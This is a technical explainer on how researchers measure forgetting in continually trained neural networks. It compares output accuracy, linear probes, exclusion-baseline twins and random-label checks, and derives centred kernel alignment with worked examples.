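Cossu and colleagues write that the new features "do not cause a large deviation" from the original performance. That is generous for BERT on QNLI, where guessing gives 50%. The original model was 27.87 points above chance and lost about 16% of that margin. RoBERTa lost about 10% of its margin. The tweet scores are also unstable. RoBERTa's rose from 54.10 after the fourth stage to 58.05 after the fifth, so a difference of two or three points between single checkpoints may not mean much.

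A change to the models complicates the comparison with fine-tuning. The language models usually have an extra layer just before the classifier. Cossu and colleagues found that freezing this layer gave very low accuracy even on the training data, and training it would have made the probe non-linear. They therefore removed it and used the last hidden layer's features for a special token that represents the whole text. This was a sensible choice, but it makes the probe scores depend on how much information each model stores at that token. BERT's original pre-training used the token to judge whether two passages belonged together, and RoBERTa's did not. That may be why BERT started higher on QNLI, and also why it lost more, since the physics stages trained only the prediction of hidden words.

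Ten of the 20 small tests in SentEval are "transfer tasks", such as judging film reviews. Cossu and colleagues scored these with logistic regression, a linear classifier. After the five stages, BERT's score was lower on all ten and RoBERTa's on nine. RoBERTa's score rose only on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, from 74.20 to 74.78. The average loss was 2.5 points for RoBERTa and 2.7 for BERT.

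The other ten tests cover properties of the sentence itself. Cossu and colleagues scored these with a small network with one hidden layer, so the results in the last four rows below are not strictly from linear probes.

| Test | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST5 (rate a film review on five levels) | 51.27 | 46.88 | 45.48 | 43.21 |
| SST2 (is the review positive?) | 89.46 | 85.67 | 84.51 | 80.62 |
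| TREC (what type of question is this?) | 93.20 | 90.20 | 92.80 | 88.40 |
| Sentence length | 87.03 | 87.33 | 86.11 | 87.58 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 43.93 | 44.67 | 41.41 | 43.80 |
| Are two neighbouring words swapped? | 90.84 | 85.89 | 88.96 | 85.96 |
| Is one word out of place? | 68.65 | 62.45 | 65.86 | 60.99 |

In both models, scores for length and grammatical depth rose slightly, while scores for detecting swapped or misplaced words fell by three to six points. Detecting those words depends on knowing what ordinary English looks like, and a model could plausibly lose that knowledge while training on physics abstracts. Sinha and colleagues' experiment with shuffled words suggested that fine-tuning on QNLI would barely reveal a loss of knowledge about word order. SentEval tests that knowledge more directly and showed a loss. The journal version acknowledges the decline but says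 it isn't catastrophic, and suggests that the models' vocabulary had become specialised in scientific text.

### Damage that output accuracy overstates

Davari and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes, gave each task its own head, and trained networks on the tasks in order with no protection against forgetting. The table gives accuracy on the first task.

| Network | Output accuracy after task 1 | Output accuracy after task 10 | Probe accuracy after task 10 |
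|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| ResNet-18, four times as wide | 83.3 | 21.2 | 70.5 |
| ResNet with 101 layers | 82.9 | 19.8 | 67.9 |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so by output accuracy the ResNet-18 had forgotten most of the first task. The probe shows much less forgetting. Davari and colleagues don't report probe accuracy from before the later tasks, but 82.2% is a reasonable substitute because the original head was a linear classifier trained together with the backbone. On that basis, representation forgetting was about 17 points, compared with a 61-point fall in output accuracy.

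Probe accuracy and output accuracy also lead to different conclusions about whether larger networks forget less. All three networks ended with an output accuracy of about 20%, but the wide network's probe accuracy ended 5.7 points above the standard network's. A wider network gives the probe more features, which could raise its accuracy even without better retention. But the wide network was only 1.1 points ahead after the first task, so most of the final difference probably comes from better retention.

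Trivedi and Melwani (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*. First-task output accuracy fell from 54.8% to zero, while probe accuracy on the last layer's features fell from 61.6% to 46.8%. Zero is below chance, presumably because the network could answer with any of the 100 classes and always chose newer ones. In the three earlier blocks of layers, probe accuracy stayed level or rose slightly.

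They conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure to access information that the network still has. Their result supports this, although the network lost about a quarter of its probe accuracy. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with pairs of image tasks. Refitted probes restored most of the first task's accuracy, but they restored all of it for only one of the training methods.

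Trivedi and Melwani also tried a "classifier reset", in which they trained a new linear head on the frozen backbone. It reached 41.5%, compared with 46.8% for the probe. The two procedures are the same in principle, so the five-point difference probably comes from how they trained the two classifiers. Small differences between probe scores from different studies are therefore weak evidence that the features differ.

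### Comparing training methods

Methods for preventing forgetting can look much less effective when forgetting is measured with a probe. One such method, Learning without Forgetting, penalises changes in the outputs of a network's old head during new training. Davari and colleagues tested it on a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, which had reached 71.59% accuracy on ImageNet. They trained the network on photographs of either 200 bird species or 67 kinds of indoor scene, then measured its ImageNet accuracy again.

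| New task | Training method | ImageNet output accuracy | ImageNet probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ordinary | 50.89 | 64.49 |
| Birds | Learning without Forgetting | 63.58 | 67.23 |
| Scenes | ordinary | 53.56 | 66.39 |
| Scenes | Learning without Forgetting | 65.27 | 67.98 |

The method's advantage is about 12 points in output accuracy but less than 3 points in probe accuracy. Most of its benefit seems to come from keeping the backbone matched to the old head, which doesn't help someone who plans to replace the head.

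A high probe score on an old task can also mean that the network has learned little from the new ones. In a longer sequence, from ImageNet to scenes, birds and flowers, a method that strongly penalised changes to important weights retained ImageNet best, but it reached only 42.1% on the scenes, compared with 56.9% for ordinary training. Probe scores, like results from fine-tuned control tasks, therefore need to be checked against how well the network learned the new tasks.

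Some networks have no output accuracy to measure. Contrastive training, for example, teaches a backbone to give similar features to related images and different features to unrelated ones, without a head that names classes. In SimCLR, the related images are altered copies of a single photograph. SupCon also counts images with the same label as related. After all ten CIFAR-100 tasks, SupCon's probe accuracy on the first task was 70.4%, compared with 64.8% for ordinary training in the same network. SimCLR's probe accuracy started lower because it had no labels, dropped after the first change of task and then stayed almost flat. SupCon's also dropped at first but then gradually improved, which is backward transfer.

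The same pattern held over a sequence of 200 tasks, each with five classes of very small ImageNet images. By the later stages, ordinary training had caught up with Learning without Forgetting in probe accuracy on the first task, and SupCon had overtaken a method that stored five old images per class and kept training on them.

These probes use all of the old task's training data, which is 5,000 images for the first part of CIFAR-100. Davari and colleagues also tried using only 50 images, five per class. They averaged the SupCon features of the five images in each class and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. This gave 48.0% accuracy on the first task, compared with 20.8% for the ordinary network's output and 70.4% for the full probe on SupCon features.

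### Why the probe looks harsh in one study and mild in the other

The measures differ in how much of the model the experimenter retrains before testing it.

| Measure | What the experimenter retrains | Damage that can lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Output accuracy | nothing | a mismatched head or damaged features |
| Probe accuracy | the head | features that no longer separate the classes linearly |
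| Accuracy after fine-tuning | the whole model | damage that the task's training data can't repair |

More retraining usually repairs more of the damage, so a damaged model tends to score lowest on output accuracy, higher with a probe and highest after fine-tuning, though the original ViT's results show that this order isn't guaranteed. The probe seems to show a lot of forgetting when Cossu and colleagues compare it with fine-tuning, but little when Davari and colleagues compare it with output accuracy.

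Cossu and colleagues couldn't have made the other comparison directly, because their models had no head for CORe50 before the experiment and so had no initial output accuracy to compare against. An experimenter could make an equivalent comparison by training a head on the original model's features and then applying it, unchanged, to the features of each later checkpoint.

The choice of comparison doesn't explain the whole difference, since probe accuracy itself fell by 60 points for ResNet101 on CORe50 and by only about 17 for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The tasks are probably part of the reason. The ten parts of CIFAR-100 are random samples of the same kind of picture, so features learned for one are useful for the others. Training on wildlife does less to preserve features for recognising the cups and scissors in CORe50. Davari and colleagues say their findings need testing on less similar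 tasks.

The length of a stage also matters. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on sequences from an invented grammar, in which several rules could express the same hidden symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half the rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their output. But their features still represented a deleted rule as equivalent to the remaining ones, and this changed only after orders of magnitude more training. Linear probes for the hidden symbols gave the same result.

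Luo and colleagues attribute the late damage to noise. Each training step moves the weights partly at random, and these movements slowly add up. If they are right, dividing the learning rate by ten means that the output takes ten times as many steps to change, but the features take a hundred times as many to degrade. Their results at three learning rates, which spanned a factor of ten, fitted this prediction. A good probe score early in a long stage therefore does not guarantee that the features will survive to the end.

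The team found a similar delay in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. French almost disappeared from its output well before 100 steps, but its internal features for French deteriorated only after that. When the team put French back into the training text before the features had deteriorated, the model recovered the language immediately. When they put it back after the features had deteriorated, the model relearned French much less readily.

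## Does a high probe score mean that nothing was forgotten?

A high probe score does not mean that nothing was forgotten. A probe measures how well a network's features separate the classes of a task, but not when the network acquired those features. The network may have had some of them before it trained on the task, and it may have lost others and learned them again from later tasks. Hess and colleagues raised this objection against researchers, including Davari and colleagues, who had concluded from probes that representations forget little. They argue that a network loses almost everything specific to a task, and that its probe score stays high because tasks have so much in common.

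Their main experiment used MiniImageNet, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, divided at random into 20 tasks of five classes each (Split MiniImageNet). They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the first 19 tasks, one after another, with no protection against forgetting, and held out the last task. They repeated the experiment with five different random divisions.

### Forgetting as a share of what a stage taught

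Relative forgetting divides the points lost on a task by the points gained while the network trained on it. For task j, after n further stages, it is

(r(j,j) − r(j+n,j)) / (r(j,j) − r(j−1,j))

The numerator is the usual absolute forgetting. The denominator is the score just after the task's own stage minus the score just before it. The numbers below are an invented example for a task with five classes.

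| | Before the stage | Just after | Several stages later | Points lost | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 60 | 80 | 65 | 15 | 75% |
| Output accuracy | 20 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 100% |

Measured in percentage points, probe accuracy fell a quarter as much as output accuracy. But the stage had raised probe accuracy by only 20 points, because the features could already separate the classes fairly well. Output accuracy started at 20%, since an untrained head can only guess among the five classes, so it had more room to rise during the stage and to fall afterward.

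The real network behaved much like this. On task 6, the probe and the output had about the same relative forgetting, and both lost nearly all of their gains. The only exceptions were the first few tasks, where relative forgetting measured by the probe levelled off after one or two more stages, well below that measured from the output.

When the stage is pre-training, the network "before the stage" is untrained, so the denominator is the task's headroom. The earlier estimate that RoBERTa lost about 2% of what it could have lost on QNLI is therefore an estimate of relative forgetting.

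Relative forgetting divides the later drop in score by the earlier gain, so it is unstable when the gain is small. If a stage adds one point and the score later drops by two, relative forgetting is 200%, and ordinary noise could produce both changes. Hess and colleagues saw erratic values with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method for images, because training on any one task added little to its score. Reporting the gain in points alongside the percentage is safer.

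### A twin that skips one task

Relative forgetting doesn't explain why the network seemed to retain the early tasks. To investigate this, Hess and colleagues trained a second network, which they call the exclusion baseline, on the same sequence with one task left out. After every stage, they probed both networks on the omitted task. The baseline can't retain anything specific to a task it never trained on, so its probe accuracy shows how much training on the other tasks helps with that one. The baseline's deficit is the full network's probe accuracy minus its own.

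| Task left out | Twin's deficit just after the task's stage (points) | Deficit at the end of the sequence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 13.2 | 1.0 |

Across the nine tasks they tested this way, the average deficit fell from about 15 points to one. All nine final values are above zero, so a trace may survive, but six are no larger than their standard errors.

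Task 1 shows that a high probe score need not mean the network kept what it learned. At the end of the sequence, the full network's probe accuracy on this task was still well above that of an untrained network, but the twin, which had never trained on the task, scored practically the same. Training on the other 18 tasks could therefore account for the full network's score. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of methods that make a trained network forget a class, likewise uses a network retrained without the class as a baseline for its probes.

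The twin also offers another explanation for the apparent robustness of self-supervised training. With Barlow Twins, the deficit was marginal even right after the task's own stage. The network had learned mostly features that suit many tasks, so it had little task-specific knowledge to lose.

These results depend on how similar the tasks are. Each MiniImageNet task is a few classes drawn at random from the same 100, so a network that skips one task still trains on many other animals and household objects. Near-total loss is also not inevitable. In the experiments by Marczak and colleagues, the network trained on CIFAR-100 alone was in effect a control that had skipped CIFAR-10. The supervised network with a projector kept about half of its advantage over that control, though this was measured after only one later stage. Hess and colleagues themselves found that Learning without Forgetting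 preserved some knowledge specific to task 6.

### What a network without forgetting would have learned

Hess and colleagues use the term knowledge accumulation for improvement in probe accuracy on a task the network never trains on. In their experiment, this accuracy rose over the training sequence with no significant declines. To find out how far it could have risen, they built an ensemble that forgets nothing. They saved a copy of the network after every stage, joined the features from all the copies into one vector, and trained a linear probe on it. The ensemble therefore had only features that the ordinary network had also learned at some stage.

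After the first task, probe accuracy on the unseen task rose by 27.4% for the ensemble and 9.3% for the ordinary network. These figures seem to be relative to the score after the first task, because the two ended only 11.6 points apart (36.5 and 24.9 points above an untrained network). If so, probe accuracy was about 64% after the first task and ended at about 82% for the ensemble and 70% for the ordinary network.

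The ensemble's probe has an unfair advantage because 19 copies of a ResNet-18 supply 9,728 features instead of 512. The team therefore compressed the features to 512 dimensions, keeping the directions in which they varied most. With this compression, the ensemble did slightly worse than before but still clearly beat the ordinary network.

Even an ensemble that forgets nothing can perform worse than a network trained on all the data together. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, a follow-up by Hess and others, divided image datasets into four random parts. A network trained on all the parts received so far consistently beat the ensemble, with and without labels, probably because a network learns some useful features only when it trains on the parts together. The gap between a model trained in stages and one trained on everything at once therefore overstates forgetting, and comparing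 the staged model with the ensemble gives a better estimate.

A method can also improve retention while reducing general ability. PackNet reserves a separate set of weights for each task, so it forgets nothing. But it gained only 19.5 points on the unseen task, less than the ordinary network, because features learned for one task helped little with another. Learning without Forgetting gained 32.1 points.

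### What a control task can miss

A control task is like the unseen task in these experiments because the model never trains on it between stages. Its score reflects general ability, which can rise while the model loses specific knowledge. Performance on the unseen task improved steadily even as the network lost nearly everything specific to earlier tasks, so measuring that task alone would have missed the forgetting.

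The 24-layer BEiT's probe accuracy on CORe50 rose over the five stages of training on wildlife photographs. The model may have kept everything it learned from ImageNet and learned more, or it may have lost some of that and picked up new features that happen to help with cups and scissors. The control score alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

The rule that control data should be closer to the original data than to the new stages' data removes part of the problem, since a stage can't easily reteach what its data doesn't contain. Physics abstracts contain little about the emotions in tweets, so a model that still recognises those emotions probably learned this earlier, in pre-training or in fine-tuning on the tweets. The rule helps less with abilities that almost any data would teach, such as basic grammar or edge detection, so controls that test specific facts are better here.

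Networks don't always relearn general features in later stages. Hess and colleagues also started the sequence from a network pre-trained on the full ImageNet, which includes the MiniImageNet classes. Its features were good at the start, but training on five classes at a time quickly destroyed much of their generality. They suggest that a network could not relearn such features from any single small task.

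In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) report almost no loss of probe accuracy in pre-trained networks, which seems to contradict this. But they measure the loss on each task from the end of that task's own stage, so they leave out anything the network lost before then.

### Does it matter where the features came from?

Whether a network kept a feature or relearned it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a working model. A feature that recognises fur is equally useful either way. Hess and colleagues accept this, and suggest that developers may not need to store old examples whose content later tasks will teach anyway. The difference does matter to a developer deciding whether old data is safe to leave out, because the network may forget anything that the new data doesn't teach.

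Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of denominator. In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) split the loss of output accuracy into its causes and found that the largest was a mismatch between the features and the head. Only a small part of the information was beyond recovery. In the invented example above, the output lost 60 points and a new head would restore 45 of them, so 75% of the output's loss is recoverable. But in the same network, the probe lost 75% of what the stage had added.

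Another reply is that fast recovery has practical value, because a developer may need only a few examples to restore an old task. But quick relearning doesn't prove that the network retained anything specific. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), networks needed less retraining each time they returned to an old task, but they also learned most new tasks increasingly quickly. To show retention, an experimenter has to compare relearning with learning something equally familiar that the network had never learned.

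In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) made this comparison in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". One copy of the model learned the fact, while a matched copy was trained on both names equally often but never together. Zhou then trained both copies on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, and after 100 steps taught each copy the original fact.

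The copy that had known the fact learned it faster in all three runs. It needed about 0.7 fewer updates, which is 18% of the roughly four that a completely new fact required. Copies that had learned a wrong answer to the same question had no advantage over the matched copies, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the faster learning.

This is evidence that a specific trace can survive, but the forgetting was only partial. Before relearning began, the copy that had known the fact still assigned a higher probability to the right answer than the matched copy did. The saving remained after Zhou adjusted for that difference, but the adjustment can't remove all of its effects. A saving of less than one update is also a small practical benefit, at least for facts this easy to teach.

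### Two studies that bear on the objection

Trivedi and Melwani know that a good probe score may not mean that knowledge survived. They therefore support their "accessibility collapse" hypothesis with three kinds of evidence that they describe as independent: saved checkpoints, linear probes and the classifier reset.

Trivedi and Melwani saved a copy of the network after each task, tested the copies once the whole sequence was over, and found that their accuracy hadn't changed. This isn't evidence that the network remembered the tasks, because an unaltered file keeps its accuracy whatever happens to the network that goes on training. Their classifier reset is a linear probe, so probing is the only evidence left. They ran no twin and report no probe of an untrained network, so they can't separate features that survived from features that the network relearned.

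One of Trivedi and Melwani's own results suggests relearning. After all ten tasks, a probe on the first block of layers scored 66.7% on the first task, up from 64.5% just after that task. Remembering can't explain an improvement, so the network must have learned something useful for the first task from later ones, as we would expect if the objection is right. The last layer's features also ended up nearly perpendicular to the original ones, at an average angle of 79 degrees. Trivedi and Melwani infer that the old knowledge survived, spread across many dimensions, but features newly learned from other tasks could give the same angle.

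So the study supports the modest claim that a new head can recover much of the accuracy, but it doesn't answer Hess and colleagues.

Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues repeated the experiment behind the objection in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), using a ResNet-18 on ten tasks from CIFAR-100. They probed the network on task 5 throughout training and averaged five runs. Probe accuracy rose while the network trained on task 5, then quickly fell back to its earlier level. Hess and colleagues had already reported the same trend on CIFAR-100, so the new result is mainly a confirmation by a separate team.

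Kozal and colleagues then looked at photographs that a network usually classifies correctly only if it has trained on them. Accuracy on these followed the same curve. More surprisingly, probes classified a substantial portion correctly even with features from stages in which the network trained on other tasks. They conclude that the photographs a network memorises when it trains on all tasks at once may differ from those it memorises when it trains in stages. But these photographs came from the training set, and the probe had apparently trained on them too, so the probe itself may have memorised some of them.

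A finding by Lanzillotta and colleagues may explain the curve. In a trained classifier, the average features of the current classes spread out along a limited set of directions, which the head uses to tell them apart. Soon after a change of task, the old classes barely differed along those directions and looked just like classes the network had never seen. Some separation remained in other directions, which new training mostly does not affect.

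According to their theory, weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradually erases what remains. At the learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001 used in their CIFAR-100 experiments, the leftover class averages would take about 69,000 steps to halve, more than four times the length of the first stage. A probe could therefore find a real remnant for a long time. But networks also partly separate classes they have never seen, so measuring the remnant still requires a twin.

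### Faults in the probe itself

The experimenter's setup can also make a probe score misleading. The most basic check is to probe an untrained network, whose random layers already turn images into features that a linear classifier can use. *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019) reports the accuracy of such probes on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

| Layer probed | Untrained network | Network trained with labels |
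|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 57.8 | 66.5 |
| Second | 55.5 | 70.1 |
| Third | 54.2 | 72.4 |
| Latest | 47.3 | 75.9 |

Training added less than nine points of probe accuracy in the earliest layer and almost 29 in the latest. Early layers therefore have little trained accuracy to lose, so a report that they "retained 100%" of their probe accuracy is weak evidence that nothing was forgotten. This may partly explain the near-perfect retention that Trivedi and Melwani found in early layers.

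*Self-supervision through Random Segments with Autoregressive Coding (RandSAC)* (2022) warns that longer feature vectors tend to give better linear probe scores. It notes that earlier studies used up to 15,360 features, while its own smaller model used 384. Comparisons between checkpoints of one network avoid this problem.

Experimenters usually set the strength of a probe's regularisation (the penalty on large weights) by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on validation data, which they hold out from training and testing. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of models that analyse brain recordings, tried seven values. In 45 of 120 cases, the best value was the strongest or weakest one tried, so a better value may have lain outside the range. If this happens at one checkpoint but not another,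 part of the measured forgetting could come from the probe's settings. Experimenters should therefore try the same wide range of values at each checkpoint.

Finally, a probe with more training data can learn more of the task by itself. Hess and colleagues used all 2,500 training images for each task. As with fine-tuning, repeating the measurement with 50 or 500 images could reveal damage that doesn't show up with the full set. To check that their conclusions didn't depend on how they trained the linear classifier, they replaced it with one that gives each image the most common label among its 20 nearest neighbours. The scores were lower, but the trends were the same.

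### A check with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much a probe learns by itself. Their "control task" is a made-up task with random labels that tests the probe rather than the model. "Random-label check" is a clearer name, because "control tasks" also refers to the unrelated tasks that detect lost general ability.

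Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the features of ELMo, an older language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

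| Probe and features | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo's first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer scored no better than the linear one on real tags but could memorise far more, which is a good argument for linear probes. Even the linear probe had more capacity than it needed. When Hewitt and Liang restricted its weight matrix to rank 10, which greatly limits the patterns it can represent, accuracy dropped to 64.0% on random tags but only to 97.0% on real tags.

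The last row suggests that a probe can miss substantial forgetting. If training had erased everything ELMo's first layer encoded about context but left the word vectors intact, this probe's score might have dropped by less than one point. The rows for ELMo's two layers show that selectivity can rise while accuracy drops slightly. Individual words were harder to identify from the second layer's features, so the probe probably relied more on what ELMo had learned about context.

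*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this check because the random task is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. In the random task, it always gets the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the features came from a randomly initialised model. Accuracy on random tags therefore depends on the features as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't measure the probe's capacity alone.

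Researchers still use versions of the check. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict from a language model's internal state whether it will solve a problem. Such a probe might only detect how far the model is into its reasoning. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main results did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

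To test for forgetting, an experimenter would run the random-label check at both checkpoints. If accuracy falls by a similar amount on real and random labels, the features may have become harder to memorise from without losing anything specific to the task. With photographs, the random labels need to be tied to something that recurs in the test set, for instance by assigning whole classes to arbitrary groups. If each photograph got its own random label, a probe would have no basis for predicting the labels of new ones. Even a highly selective probe can't show whether the network kept its features from an earlier stage or relearned them later.

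## How does centred kernel alignment measure change inside the network?

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs two checkpoints represent as similar and scores the match from 0 to 1. It therefore measures representational drift rather than forgetting. Unlike control tasks and probes, it needs no labels, and its result is not limited to one task.

CKA compares the similarities among inputs instead of comparing activations number by number, because in cases like the shuffled-features example, every activation changes while the information survives. Trained networks can behave in a similar way. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) tracked the activations of old inputs in networks that continued to be trained on old examples. The activations for individual inputs changed, but the similarities among the inputs stayed largely the same.

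### From activations to a score

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Using it to compare two checkpoints takes five steps.

1. Pass n inputs through the earlier checkpoint and record one layer's activations in a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each feature.
2. Pass the same inputs, in the same order, through the later checkpoint and record the same layer's activations in a matrix Y.
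3. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean from that column.
4. For each checkpoint, take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives two n-by-n tables of similarities between inputs, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
5. Treat each table as one long vector and take the cosine of the angle between the two. That is, multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors.

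Suppose a layer has two features, and four inputs A, B, C and D give the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each feature already averages zero, so centring changes nothing. The table of similarities is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

If further training rotates all the activations by a quarter turn, A moves to (0, 1), B to (0, −1), C to (−1, 0) and D to (1, 0). Every activation changes, but the dot products between them stay the same, so the CKA is 1.

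If training instead triples the first feature, A moves to (3, 0) and B to (−3, 0), while C and D do not move. The entries of 1 and −1 for A and B become 9 and −9. The products of matching entries add up to 4 × 9 + 4 × 1 = 40. The lengths of the two vectors are √8 and √328, so the CKA is 40 / (√8 × √328) = 0.78.

The score can also be 0. Suppose the later checkpoint has a single feature, equal to 1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. A and B, which the old layer placed at opposite ends, are now identical, and the products of matching entries add up to zero.

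Centring matters because training can add a constant to a feature without changing how the inputs differ. If training added 10 to the first feature of all four inputs, the CKA would still be 1. Without centring, the same calculation would give 0.007.

### The formulas

The general definition uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistical measure of dependence between two sets of variables:

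HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H is the centring matrix I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. Multiplying a table by H on both sides has the same effect as centring the activations beforehand. In the example with the tripled feature, HSIC(K, L) is 40/9, HSIC(K, K) is 8/9 and HSIC(L, L) is 328/9. The ninths cancel, so the CKA is again 0.78.

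K and L can hold other kernels, which are measures of similarity that behave like dot products. Kornblith and colleagues also tried one that falls off exponentially with the squared distance between two inputs, which gives more weight to close neighbours. Its results were similar in most of their experiments, and nearly everyone now uses plain dot products. That version is linear CKA, and for centred activations it simplifies to

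CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The two versions agree because the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ add up to tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), which equals ‖YᵀX‖². The simpler formula saves memory when inputs outnumber features. With 10,000 inputs and 512 features, its matrices are 512 by 512, while the tables of similarities are 10,000 by 10,000.

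Davari and colleagues misprint this formula in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, squaring both norms in the denominator. The same mistake appears in an appendix to *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020), whose CKA results Davari and colleagues discuss. With the extra squares, comparing the four original activations with themselves gives 0.125 instead of 1. Both papers correctly state that CKA does not depend on the overall scale of the activations. The misprinted formula does depend on it, so the error is probably only in the text, not in the code.

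Linear CKA is equivalent to the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in 1976, and to a coefficient that the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker described in 1951.

### Which changes lower the score

CKA stays at 1 when training rotates the activations, reflects them, reorders the features or multiplies them all by the same number. It falls when training stretches some features more than others, as in the example that scored 0.78. A linear probe can often compensate by adjusting its weights, so CKA can fall even when probe accuracy does not.

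Kornblith and colleagues rejected indexes that stay the same under every invertible linear change to the activations. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which earlier studies had used to compare networks, is one such index. It finds pairs of directions, one in each set of activations, along which the two sets are most correlated across inputs.

If a layer has at least as many features as there are inputs, an invertible linear map can turn almost any set of activations into any other. If X and Y are activation matrices of the same size, with one row per input and linearly independent rows, we can add rows to each to get square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and XA = Y. A similarity index that ignores all invertible linear maps therefore has to treat X and Y as the same, whatever the two networks have learned. This is a practical problem because some layers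 have more features than their training set has examples.

The other reason holds for any number of inputs. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to learn fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, so the scale of each direction affects what a network learns. Networks trained from different random weights also tend to agree on their largest directions. CCA gives every direction the same weight, while linear CKA weights them by size:

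CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

The vectors uᵢ and vⱼ are the principal components of X and Y, the main patterns of variation across the inputs, and λᵢ and μⱼ measure how much variation each accounts for. A pattern with a tenth of another's variation at both checkpoints therefore gets only a hundredth of the weight.

This weighting is useful for studying forgetting because it lets CKA detect when features shrink. Gu and colleagues found that features for old tasks can shrink until a probe has trouble using them, which an index that ignores all invertible linear changes can't detect. But CKA is hardly affected by changes to patterns that were small to begin with, even if a task depends on them.

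To test the index, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image network from different random weights. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 1.4% and 10.6% for two versions of CCA.

The result was less clear for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The team repeated the test with 12-sublayer translation models, recording activations at four points within each sublayer. Linear CKA was right between 74% and 96% of the time, and the better version of CCA beat it at three of the four points. The inputs were 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of features, so the problem described by the theorem did not arise. CKA is a reasonable choice for language models, but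 this test does not show that it is better than CCA for them. The test also does not involve forgetting. It shows that CKA can find similarities between networks trained separately on the same task, whereas two checkpoints of one model share most of their training history.

### Mapping every layer

Researchers usually compute CKA for every layer of one checkpoint against every layer of the other and plot the scores as a coloured grid. Each cell on the diagonal compares a layer with its later version, so low scores there show where training changed the network. High scores away from the diagonal mean a layer resembles a layer at a different depth.

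Some patterns in these maps come from the architecture. A ResNet has shortcuts that carry activations past groups of layers and add them back in. Kornblith and colleagues found that activations recorded just after a shortcut rejoins resemble one another more than they resemble the activations in between, which produces a checkerboard pattern in the map.

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found large blocks of consecutive layers with nearly identical representations in very wide or very deep ResNets. Smaller networks developed the same blocks when they had less training data. Within a block, a single principal component accounted for most of the variation, and removing it made the block almost disappear. A CKA score between such layers therefore mainly compares their dominant components. Comparing the original checkpoint's layers with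 one another first is a sensible precaution, because it shows which patterns were there before the new training.

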